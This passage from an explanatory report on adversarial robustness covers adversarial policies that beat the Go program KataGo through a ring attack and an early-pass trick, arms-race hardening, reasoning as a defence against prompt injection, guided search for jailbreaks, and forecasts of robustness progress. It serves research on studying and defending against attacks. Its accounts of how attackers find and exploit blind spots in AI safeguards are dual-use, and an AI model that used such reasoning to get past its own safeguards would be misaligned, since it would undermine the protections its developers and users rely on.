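| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models chose from 1,000 labels and the first three from 30, so the two groups' scores are not comparable. The gains from reasoning fit the hypothesis, but with only 200 pictures, the first model's 6.5-point gain is not clearly different from the second's 9.5-point gain. The result for InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model built to reason at length, is more persuasive. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens produced little gain before the team adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, but a significant gain afterwards.

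Together, the studies suggest that reasoning helps when the rule is clear, the model can read the attacked input correctly, and nothing that happens during the reasoning can do damage. Planted instructions meet these conditions better than requests for dangerous knowledge do, because a user can easily state the rule that the model should ignore them. But an agent often has to act on what an email says, and then the rule is no longer simple. Reasoning is also a weak defence for vision, unless developers first do the adversarial training that reasoning might have replaced.

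### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

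Wang and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first older, weaker versions and then stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would make in any position but could not see the network's weights.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead because of a detail in the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass until passing was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

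They repeated the training against the repaired program, and the second adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's small groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or so before it loses the ring. This adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

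The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. But the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs who play normally. This is evidence that it exploits a particular blind spot in KataGo and is not simply a better player.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. The adversary won 6.1% of games against one of these programs, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo, without training on either.

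More search, the Go counterpart of longer reasoning, helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. With a million visits per move it lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72%. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on expensive home hardware.

### Attempts to harden Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly changed version of the ring attack.

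Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's training on ring positions, which its developers had continued and expanded. This defence had reduced an adversary's win rate to 0%, but the rate recovered to 92% after further training that took 8% of the compute used for the defended program. By May 2024 the developers had also added positions from the newer attacks, and another version of the ring attack still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

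The team also found a new kind of attack on the December 2023 version. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently playing as if it could capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network makes this mistake even though its input includes which moves the rule forbids.

For the second defence, the team trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then trained KataGo to beat that adversary, and repeated the cycle nine times. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary. With a modest amount of search, each version of KataGo beat its latest opponent more than 95% of the time and also beat the earlier ones, but it still lost to the next adversary. The table compares the attacks for which the compute shares are known.

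| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Early pass | 1 (no search) | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo after the arms race | Ring, last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
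| KataGo after the arms race | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

The last row is the hardest test, because that adversary had never trained against the intermediate versions of KataGo. It still learned a ring attack, though one that looked different, and it won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The arms race had therefore made attacks harder, particularly against a program that searches a lot.

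The third defence used a different kind of network. Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might stop them evaluating large rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. After further training, the ring adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games when the new program used 512 visits.

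These results make the network's design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face a strategy it would not choose. They do not rule out that deep learning has a more general weakness, or that a much larger transformer would do better.

### Why a board game is strong evidence

Several common explanations for adversarial weakness do not apply to Go. KataGo passed human level long ago, so a lack of general skill does not explain its weakness. Its opponent can make only legal moves and cannot tamper with the program's input. The rules settle who won, so there is no judge to fool or vague policy to interpret. A perfect player would be both accurate and robust, so the task does not force a trade-off between the two. The ring attack is also simple enough that a novice can quickly be taught to defend against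 it.

Go programs also train by playing copies of themselves that are trying to win. This resembles adversarial training, and many people hoped it would make the programs robust, but the copies have the same blind spots. The weakness therefore went undiscovered through years of training and professional use, until researchers deliberately searched for it.

The Go results may not apply to other AI systems, mainly because self-play may make Go programs unusually fragile. Language models learn mostly from human text, which contains a wider range of strategies and mistakes, so they may have fewer weaknesses of this kind, or different ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be a special case and suggest attacking strong systems in other games. Another reason for doubt is that the defenders had few resources by the standards of large AI companies.

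A full defence may still be possible in Go. Defending against any one known attack took little compute, and in the arms race the team spent 18 times as much compute on finding attacks as on training KataGo to resist them. If researchers could find varied attacks with much less compute, KataGo could train on enough of them to cover the whole family. Tseng and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, training against a population of different opponents or letting the program keep learning while under attack.

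## Average-case and worst-case performance: which gaps scaling closes

KataGo plays Go far better than any professional, yet it loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. The first result reflects average-case performance, or how often a system succeeds on inputs from its ordinary use. The second reflects worst-case performance, or how well a system does on the inputs hardest for it, within stated limits. Scaling has raised average-case performance on many tasks but has had much less effect on worst-case performance.

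### The two measures as formulas

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out both measures. Let D be the distribution of inputs that a system meets, m(x) its output for the input x, y the correct answer, and ℓ the loss. The expected error is

E = average over (x, y) drawn from D of ℓ(m(x), y)

and the worst-case error is

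W = maximum over every (x, y) that can occur in D of ℓ(m(x), y)

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and D consists of a million equally likely inputs. A model that fails on 1,000 of them has an E of 0.001 and a W of 1. If its developers fix 999 of those failures, E drops to 0.000001, but W stays at 1 until they fix the last one.

Nobody can calculate W for a real network, because that would mean checking every possible input and knowing which inputs can occur. Researchers use a compromise called the local adversarial risk:

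A = average over (x, y) drawn from D of [ maximum over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(m(x′), y) ]

A is the average loss over ordinary inputs, with each input scored on its worst nearby version. If the loss is again 1 or 0, A is the share of inputs that an ideal attacker could make the model get wrong, so robust accuracy is 1 − A. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has an E of about 0.05 and an A of 1.

E is also much easier to measure. A random sample of test inputs gives an unbiased estimate of E. Estimating A requires an attack, and a weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues call the size of this error the model's obscurity to that attack. One defence, which cleans up each photograph before classifying it, scored 75% on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 when they repeated its original test. Their stronger attack cut the score to 0%, so the defence's obscurity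 to the original attack was 75 points.

Training lowers E directly. Each update uses examples drawn from something close to D, so each type of input affects the weights in proportion to how often it appears. If a failure affects one input in a million, there is about a 5% chance that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples include an input that triggers it. A billion examples would include about 1,000 such inputs. As a rough rule, training on n examples cannot directly correct failures much rarer than one in n, so ten times the data can correct failures about ten times as rare.

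Adversarial examples are far too rare for this to help. A precise pattern of tiny changes to thousands of brightness values practically never occurs by chance, so no realistic amount of ordinary data contains it. Ordinary training removes such a failure only if something the network learns from common pictures happens to rule it out. Adversarial training replaces E with A as the goal, so the search for failures becomes part of training.

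### A failure rate of one in a million

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, and failures are independent. The formula for repeated prompt injections also gives the chance of at least one dangerous answer. The table shows how that chance changes as the developer makes failures rarer.

| Failure rate | 1,000 ordinary requests | A million random tries |
|---|---|---|
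| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |

The ordinary user is safe in every row. The person making random tries has better odds than the table shows, because they can make more than a million tries. If the failure rate falls tenfold, ten million tries give them the same 63% chance that a million gave before. At a tenth of a cent per try, that raises their cost from $1,000 to $10,000.

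Most attackers guide their search instead of trying prompts at random. Suppose a failure occurs only when a prompt combines six particular choices, each out of ten options. A random prompt gets them all right one time in a million. An attacker who can tell when any single choice is right can find them one at a time, in at most 60 tries. If the developer makes failures ten times rarer, so that the prompt needs a seventh choice, random search takes ten times as many tries on average, while guided search takes at most 70.

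Real systems don't give feedback this clear, but they do give attackers some information. An attacker can use an image classifier's gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. Someone attacking a chatbot can learn from the wording of its refusals and from experience with other models. In FAR AI's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an expert's combinations of known techniques were universal jailbreaks about 25 times as often as random combinations. Hiding a classifier's scores or banning accounts after failed attempts protects a model partly by denying attackers this information.

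Even without an attacker, rare failures matter when a system has many users. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a system that handles a billion requests a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers. The company running it could collect these and train on them, which is how average-case gaps usually close.

### Five possible marks of a gap that resists scaling

If the difference between E and W explains why some weaknesses persist, it should be possible to recognise those weaknesses in advance. Five marks seem plausible:

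- Someone searches for the failures, and can search again after each repair.
- The failures lie outside the training data.
- Correct behaviour is costly to label, so developers cannot easily make training examples of it.
- A repair for one kind of failure does not carry over to the next kind.
- Success needs near-certainty, so a system that is right 99% of the time is still not good enough.

Checking them takes some gaps that scaling closed as well as some that it did not.

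### Photographs chosen because models failed on them

In 2019, one of the clearest weaknesses of image classifiers involved unaltered photographs. To build ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 such photographs, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded pictures of 200 familiar classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They showed ten crops of each picture to two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, and discarded the picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Then they picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, 8,925 of 81,413 photographs survived the filter, and 80 went into the final collection.

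DenseNet-121, a network with a different design that wasn't used in the filtering, got about 2% of the ImageNet-A pictures right. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people get about 90% on ImageNet-A.

At first, the gap seemed hard to close. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the usual ways of varying training pictures hardly helped, that adversarial training made things worse, and that ten times as much training data added less than 10 points. They thought better network designs were more promising. But in 2021 Radford, Kim and colleagues reported a score of 77.1% for OpenAI's CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, and in 2022 Yu, Wang and colleagues reported 90.2% for a Google model in *CoCa*. CLIP had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, about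 300 times as many as the standard ImageNet training set. At less than 10 points for each tenfold increase, that much data should have added less than 25 points, but CLIP gained about 75. CLIP also had a different design and learned from captions instead of class labels, so data alone may not explain the gain.

Performance on corrupted images followed a similar course. The standard test, ImageNet-C, adds 15 types of damage, including blur, bad weather and digital noise, to ordinary ImageNet photographs (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, 2021). Its score is an error rate relative to AlexNet, which scores 100 by definition, so lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who created the test in 2019, measured about 77 for ResNet-50. In 2020, Xie, Luong and colleagues reported 28.3 for a much larger network that had also trained on 300 million unlabelled pictures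 (*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*).

Two facts help explain why scaling worked on ImageNet-A. First, the failures were common. About 11% of the dragonfly photographs got through the filter, which kept only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, though some of those probably had the wrong tag or showed no clear dragonfly. A training set of hundreds of millions of web pictures contains many examples of failures that common. Second, the pictures were filtered only once, against ResNet-50. If someone repeated the filtering with CLIP, CLIP would score close to zero on the new collection, because the filter would keep only pictures CLIP got wrong.

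CLIP did well on ImageNet-A, but small deliberate changes to a picture still fool it. In *Deep Learning*, a 2021 talk, Carlini draws the same distinction between natural and adversarial shifts in a model's inputs. For natural shifts, he said CLIP helps and advised training on more data, especially data with the kind of shift one cares about. For adversarial shifts, he cited the thirteen published defences that he and his co-authors had broken. His advice about training data is hard to follow against an attacker, who chooses the shift after training ends.

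### Automated driving

Driverless cars are an intermediate case because they have to deal with rare events, but few people deliberately cause those events. The 2026 safety data are good enough to show both average performance and some of the unusual failures.

Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

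These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study also found a lower crash rate. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, ranging from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

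The average leaves out a series of odd failures, most of which led to recalls. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means a software update:

- In some circumstances, cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights drove on before the lights went off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also carries Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.
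- In April 2026 an empty car drove slowly into a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles.
- By June, Waymo cars had driven onto closed stretches of freeway at least 13 times. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and kept them off freeways while it worked on a fix, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).
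- In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported.

Thirteen wrong turns barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down such cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's human benchmark also covers only surface streets, so it gives no direct evidence about freeways.

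Still, Waymo's fleet finds its own failures by driving. Infobae puts a typical person's lifetime driving at 850,000 miles. Someone who drives that far has about an 8% chance of encountering a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles. The fleet has driven far enough to encounter it about 27 times, and a repair then reaches every car. The fleet usually encounters common failures before rare ones, so each repair removes about as much risk as any repair could. But an attacker would target whatever failure remained, however rare.

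Waymo can also refuse difficult inputs. It took its cars off freeways and used its maps to restrict driving in bad weather. A company with a public chatbot has fewer ways to block hostile inputs. Even with these advantages, Waymo's project began in 2009 but didn't open a public service until 2020.

### How the marks do on the cases

The table shows how the five marks apply to these cases and to the three that have resisted scaling. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

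| Mark | ImageNet-A and corruptions (closed) | Driving (closed on average) | Robust accuracy (open) | Go (open) | Jailbreaks (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search for failures | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside the training data | Yes, in 2019 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Correct behaviour costly to label | No | Mostly no | No | No | Often |
| Repairs do not carry over | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
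| Needs near-certainty | No | Yes | No | No | For the worst requests |

The cases that remain open are the ones that face repeated search for failures. The lock example gives a reason to expect this apart from the cases themselves, since it shows that guided search can find failures with little effort even when they are very rare. But the search must respond to the system. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles did not change as the models improved, and the models caught up. Casual searching is not enough either, since years of professional use did not reveal KataGo's ring weakness.

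A gap can close even when an attacker is searching for failures. Howe and colleagues trained language models to resist one automated attack on simple tasks, such as spotting spam, until the attack almost always failed. A program could produce the training attacks, and the test used the same kind of attack. A defender's prospects seem to depend on whether it can find the attacker's next idea with about as little effort as the attacker can.

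**Failures on inputs unlike the training data** are a poor guide to which gaps scaling will close. ImageNet-A's photographs were very unlike the ImageNet training set by the usual statistical measure, but the gap closed once models trained on a wider range of pictures. A stricter version of this mark would count only failures that no one can collect data on in advance. An attacker who responds to the finished model produces such failures, so the stricter version adds little to the mark about search.

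The **cost of labelling** is a weaker explanation. Attacked pictures need no new labels, since a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a dog, and Uesato and colleagues point out that this holds because the changes are kept small enough. In Go, the rules decide who won. Yet both gaps remain open. Labelling probably does hold back work on jailbreaks, where even automated graders often miss real successes. It could matter more for attacks with no limit on the size of the change, because a large change can alter the right answer and someone then has to decide what it is. The cases here do not test that.

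**Repairs that do not carry over** appear in all the cases, but this mark is partly circular, because a gap where each repair fails to help with the next failure is almost by definition one that stays open. The mark is useful mainly because it shows up early; attackers had beaten ten detectors of altered images by 2017. It can also mislead. Someone applying it to ImageNet-A in 2019 would have seen several repairs fail and called the gap resistant, two years before CLIP narrowed it. Failed repairs are better evidence when they include a large increase in training data, as they do for robust accuracy.

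**Near-certainty** is the least successful of the five. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a serious crash only about once in 5 million miles, and Waymo's cars appear to do better. The target for robust accuracy is much easier, about 90% if people are the standard, but the best models have not reached it. Near-certainty becomes a requirement when an attacker can make unlimited attempts, and in that case the requirement results from the attacker's search.

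Of the five marks, repeated search holds up, failed repairs hold up as a warning sign, and the other three seem to describe particular cases. Even these conclusions rest on little evidence. Driving is unclear, which leaves four cases. If a mark had nothing to do with scaling and its yes or no in each case were a coin toss, it would match all four one time in 16, and at least one of five such marks would do so 28% of the time. Whoever chose the marks already knew how the cases had turned out, which makes a match even more likely. The three open cases are also similar, since all involve neural networks under attack. Developers also spent different amounts of money on the open and closed cases, which may explain part of the contrast.

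A fairer test would use cases whose outcomes nobody has seen yet. For example, if the mark about search is right, AI agents will make steadily fewer ordinary mistakes over the next few years, but skilled attackers who can study the newest model will still be able to hijack it.

### Whether rising attack costs mean a slowly closing gap

A good deal of evidence suggests that the resistant gaps are closing too, only more slowly than the others. AISI's experts needed over 7 hours to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, about 40 times as long as for a system released six months earlier. In Go, nine rounds of hardening made KataGo more difficult to attack, at least when it searched a lot. On CIFAR-10, attackers could make the best model misclassify 56% of test images in 2017 and 26% in 2024.

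The objection is right if "solved" means that finding a failure takes more effort than it is worth. Making failures harder to find is progress towards that point, so a gap doesn't necessarily resist scaling just because some attack always works.

Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved much more slowly than accuracy on ImageNet-A, where the share of failures fell from 98% to 10% in three years. If the share of failures on CIFAR-10 had kept falling at its 2017–2024 rate, it would have reached roughly 21% in 2026, a robust accuracy of 79%. The best claim so far is 75%, and it comes from the designers themselves. At that 2017–2024 rate, models would have reached about 90%, the estimated human accuracy, around 2033.

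The effort needed to attack a system can also fall over time, whereas scores on a fixed set of photographs do not. It took a research team to find the ring attack, but afterwards people could use it without a computer. Measurements made just after a repair can also overestimate the effort needed. Training KataGo on ring positions stopped one adversary completely, but the adversary recovered with further training that took only 8% of the compute KataGo had needed.

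The best evidence that the gap is slowly closing would come from repeating the same measurement. If the time to find a biological jailbreak rose 40-fold every six months, it would go from 7 hours to 280 hours, and within a year to 11,200 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one expert. Few attackers could spend that long. AISI has published only two of these measurements. A third, by attackers free to study the newest system, would show whether the time is still rising at close to that rate.

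## What forecasters predicted about robustness and what happened

A contest that opened in August 2021 asked forecasters for numerical predictions about robustness and three ordinary abilities before anyone knew the results. Most explanations of why robustness has lagged, by contrast, come from people who already knew that it had.

### The contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of the three authors of *Jailbroken*, ran the contest with his research group on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on his blog Bounded Regret, introduced six questions, two about the geopolitics of AI and four about what AI systems would be able to do. Each of those four asked for the best result that any system would have reached on one benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025:

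- MATH, a set of competition problems for high school students
- MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from high school to professional level
- Something Something v2, a test of video recognition
- robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each date, which shows what they expected and how sure they were. Platforms like Hypermind typically pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. One common rule for yes-or-no questions pays 1 − (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely earns 0.79 on average by saying 70%, and 0.70 by saying 100%.

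The prizes were small, at $5,000 per benchmark for all four dates. Steinhardt estimated that the 60 to 70 participants earned about $20 per question on average. The platform also limited how wide a distribution could be, so some forecasters had to appear more confident than they were.

### June 2022

The table compares the forecasters' central estimates with the best results on the first target date.

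| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference | Inside the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Yes |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. The best model from 2020 had reached 65.87%, and the record had risen by less than a point since then. Forecasters had expected a rise of about 4.5 points.

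Careless forecasting does not seem to explain the MATH surprise. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that 2026 forecast.

The contrast between MATH and robustness is partly due to luck, though. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. Steinhardt puts the previous best at about 7%, below the forecast of 12.7%. If Google had waited one more day, MATH would also have fallen short of its forecast, and the contest's results would have looked evenly split between faster and slower progress than predicted.

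### The later targets

The forecasters' remaining predictions for MATH were far too low. In 2021 they predicted top scores of 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), and OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024. On MMLU, the best score in June 2023 was 86.4%, compared with Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5%, made a year earlier.

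That second review scored only MATH and MMLU. For robust accuracy, the forecast for June 2022 was 70.4%. A model on the RobustBench leaderboard passed that in 2023, with 70.69%, so the forecasters were roughly a year early. The record rose to 73.71% in 2024 and was still there in June 2025, the last target date.

Robust accuracy rose by about 7 points between 2022 and 2024, more than forecasters had expected for the earlier period, when progress fell short of their predictions. The record seems to jump when a team finds a better source of training images or pays for a larger training run, and June 2022 fell between two jumps. The stall since 2024 has lasted longer than the 2022 shortfall and followed a deliberate attempt to scale up, so it is better evidence that the problem is hard to solve.

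### Whether neglect explains the shortfall

Robustness may have lagged because too few people worked on it, or because they had too little money. The evidence leads to different conclusions about these two explanations.

Researchers gave the problem plenty of attention (Bartoldson and colleagues call it "long-studied"), but many published defences failed when others re-tested them.

The record CIFAR-10 model took more than 10²¹ operations to train. A language model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10²³, up to about 600 times as much. No company sells a classifier for 32-by-32 pictures, so nobody has had a commercial reason to train one with that much computation.

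If a shortage of compute were the whole explanation, using more should close the gap. More compute did help between 2022 and 2024, but training a robust classifier with as much compute as that language model would still provide less than a millionth of the 10³⁰ operations that the scaling law predicts are needed for human-level robustness. Ordinary compute budgets would be enough only if that estimate were far too high.

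Language models provide a second test of the neglect explanation, because their developers have money. Heavy spending on safeguards has made jailbreaks harder to find, as that explanation would predict, but it has not eliminated them.

Slow progress can also cause low spending, because researchers and funders tend to leave a problem when returns shrink. This may be part of why many moved from image classifiers to language models. Robustness received less money than language models, but this does not show that more money would have solved it.

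The clearest difference between the benchmarks is that some improve without anyone working on them. Steinhardt notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 86.4% on MMLU with no extra training for that test. He roughly estimated that 11 points of the 2023 gain on MATH came from a larger model with better and longer general training, and 8 from training on step-by-step solutions, less 1 point because the model saw less mathematical text than Minerva. By that estimate, general progress produced more than half of the gain even on MATH. General progress adds almost nothing to robust accuracy, which improves only when someone does adversarial training, so neglect holds back robustness more than other abilities.

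The pessimistic scaling law for robustness deserves caution, because a similar warning about the MATH benchmark was soon outdated. The 2021 paper that introduced MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and warned that progress would need better algorithms and not just scale. Better methods arrived within about a year. Bartoldson and colleagues gave the same warning about robustness in 2024, and two years later nothing comparable to Minerva had appeared.

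### Chance, and the ceiling on the benchmark

Spoiled pictures seem to limit accuracy to about 90%, but that limit can't explain the 2022 result of 66.6%, which is more than 20 points lower.

Chance is harder to dismiss as an explanation. If each benchmark were equally likely to land above or below its forecast, independently of the others, exactly one of the four would fall short a quarter of the time, and robustness would be the only one to fall short one time in 16. The benchmarks weren't really independent, since MATH and MMLU both rose because of better language models. The 3.8-point miss was also within the range the forecasters thought plausible.

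The contest's 2022 results alone are weak evidence that robustness is unusually hard. The re-tests of defences and the Go experiments deserve much more weight, because researchers tested many systems and studied why those systems failed.

### How people have used the results

Steinhardt found the robustness result "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. Other writers on AI risk have since cited it as an example of safety research not keeping pace, though at least one acknowledged that it is an isolated data point.

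That reading treats CIFAR-10, a set of small images, as a stand-in for safety in general. Safety research also covers whether a model is honest, whether it pursues its users' goals and whether developers can detect when it doesn't, and a network's response to altered pixels is weak evidence about any of these. Even within robustness, the effort needed to find some jailbreaks has risen sharply since 2022. The result does support a narrower worry, that a safety property will fall behind if scaling doesn't improve it and nobody works on it specifically.

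People debating when advanced AI will arrive have mostly cited the MATH result. A participant in a large forecasting tournament in 2022 used the contest's 50.3% as a warning not to underestimate future progress. A reader of Eli Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) argued that all the forecasts seemed to be wrong in the same direction, so human-level AI should also come sooner than expected.

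Lifland, who had taken part in the contest and badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, replied that people should not change their views too much based on so few data points. He pointed to an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which had found weak and inconclusive evidence that the community there overestimated progress. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding.

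The reader's premise was also slightly wrong, because the robustness forecast had erred in the opposite direction. Four questions is a very small sample. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, reviewed 111 AI forecasting questions that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers.

Lifland moved his median date for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050, partly because of the MATH result. Transformative AI here means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. He said he had no clear model for turning a surprising benchmark result into a new date and was adjusting by intuition, based on how surprising the result felt. Nothing in his account suggests that the robustness result moved his date in either direction.

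### Forecasts of capabilities since then

Forecasters have become better at predicting benchmarks. Steinhardt judged that he and the Metaculus crowd had been well calibrated for June 2023, with the results on both MATH and MMLU inside their ranges. The Hypermind forecasters did worst, and missed MMLU badly for the second year running. Superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, were also too cautious. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, which a model had passed by June 2023.

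The same tournament covered many risks besides AI, and expertise mattered less across that wider set. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall.

A newer survey asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, to make predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

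| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer's screen) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

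In 2021 the forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by about 6 points in a year, which was about an eighth of the actual 43-point gain. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast anticipated more than half of the gain even on Cybench, where the underestimate was worst. The starting scores make the 2025 forecasts look a little better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 results, announced while the survey was open, had already raised FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7%.

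The two groups also differed. Half of the 2025 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they may have predicted fast progress because they expected it from AI in general. But within the survey, people with such short timelines predicted no more accurately than the rest.

The best score on SWE-Bench Verified fell 7 points short of its forecast, a larger miss than the one for robustness in 2022. Yet software engineering was not stuck, since the best score rose by about 26 points in the year. A shortfall can just mean that the forecasters were too optimistic, and it takes several years of results to tell that apart from a lack of progress.

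The respondents did less well on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. The survey had no question about robustness, so it did not retest the contrast that Steinhardt found.

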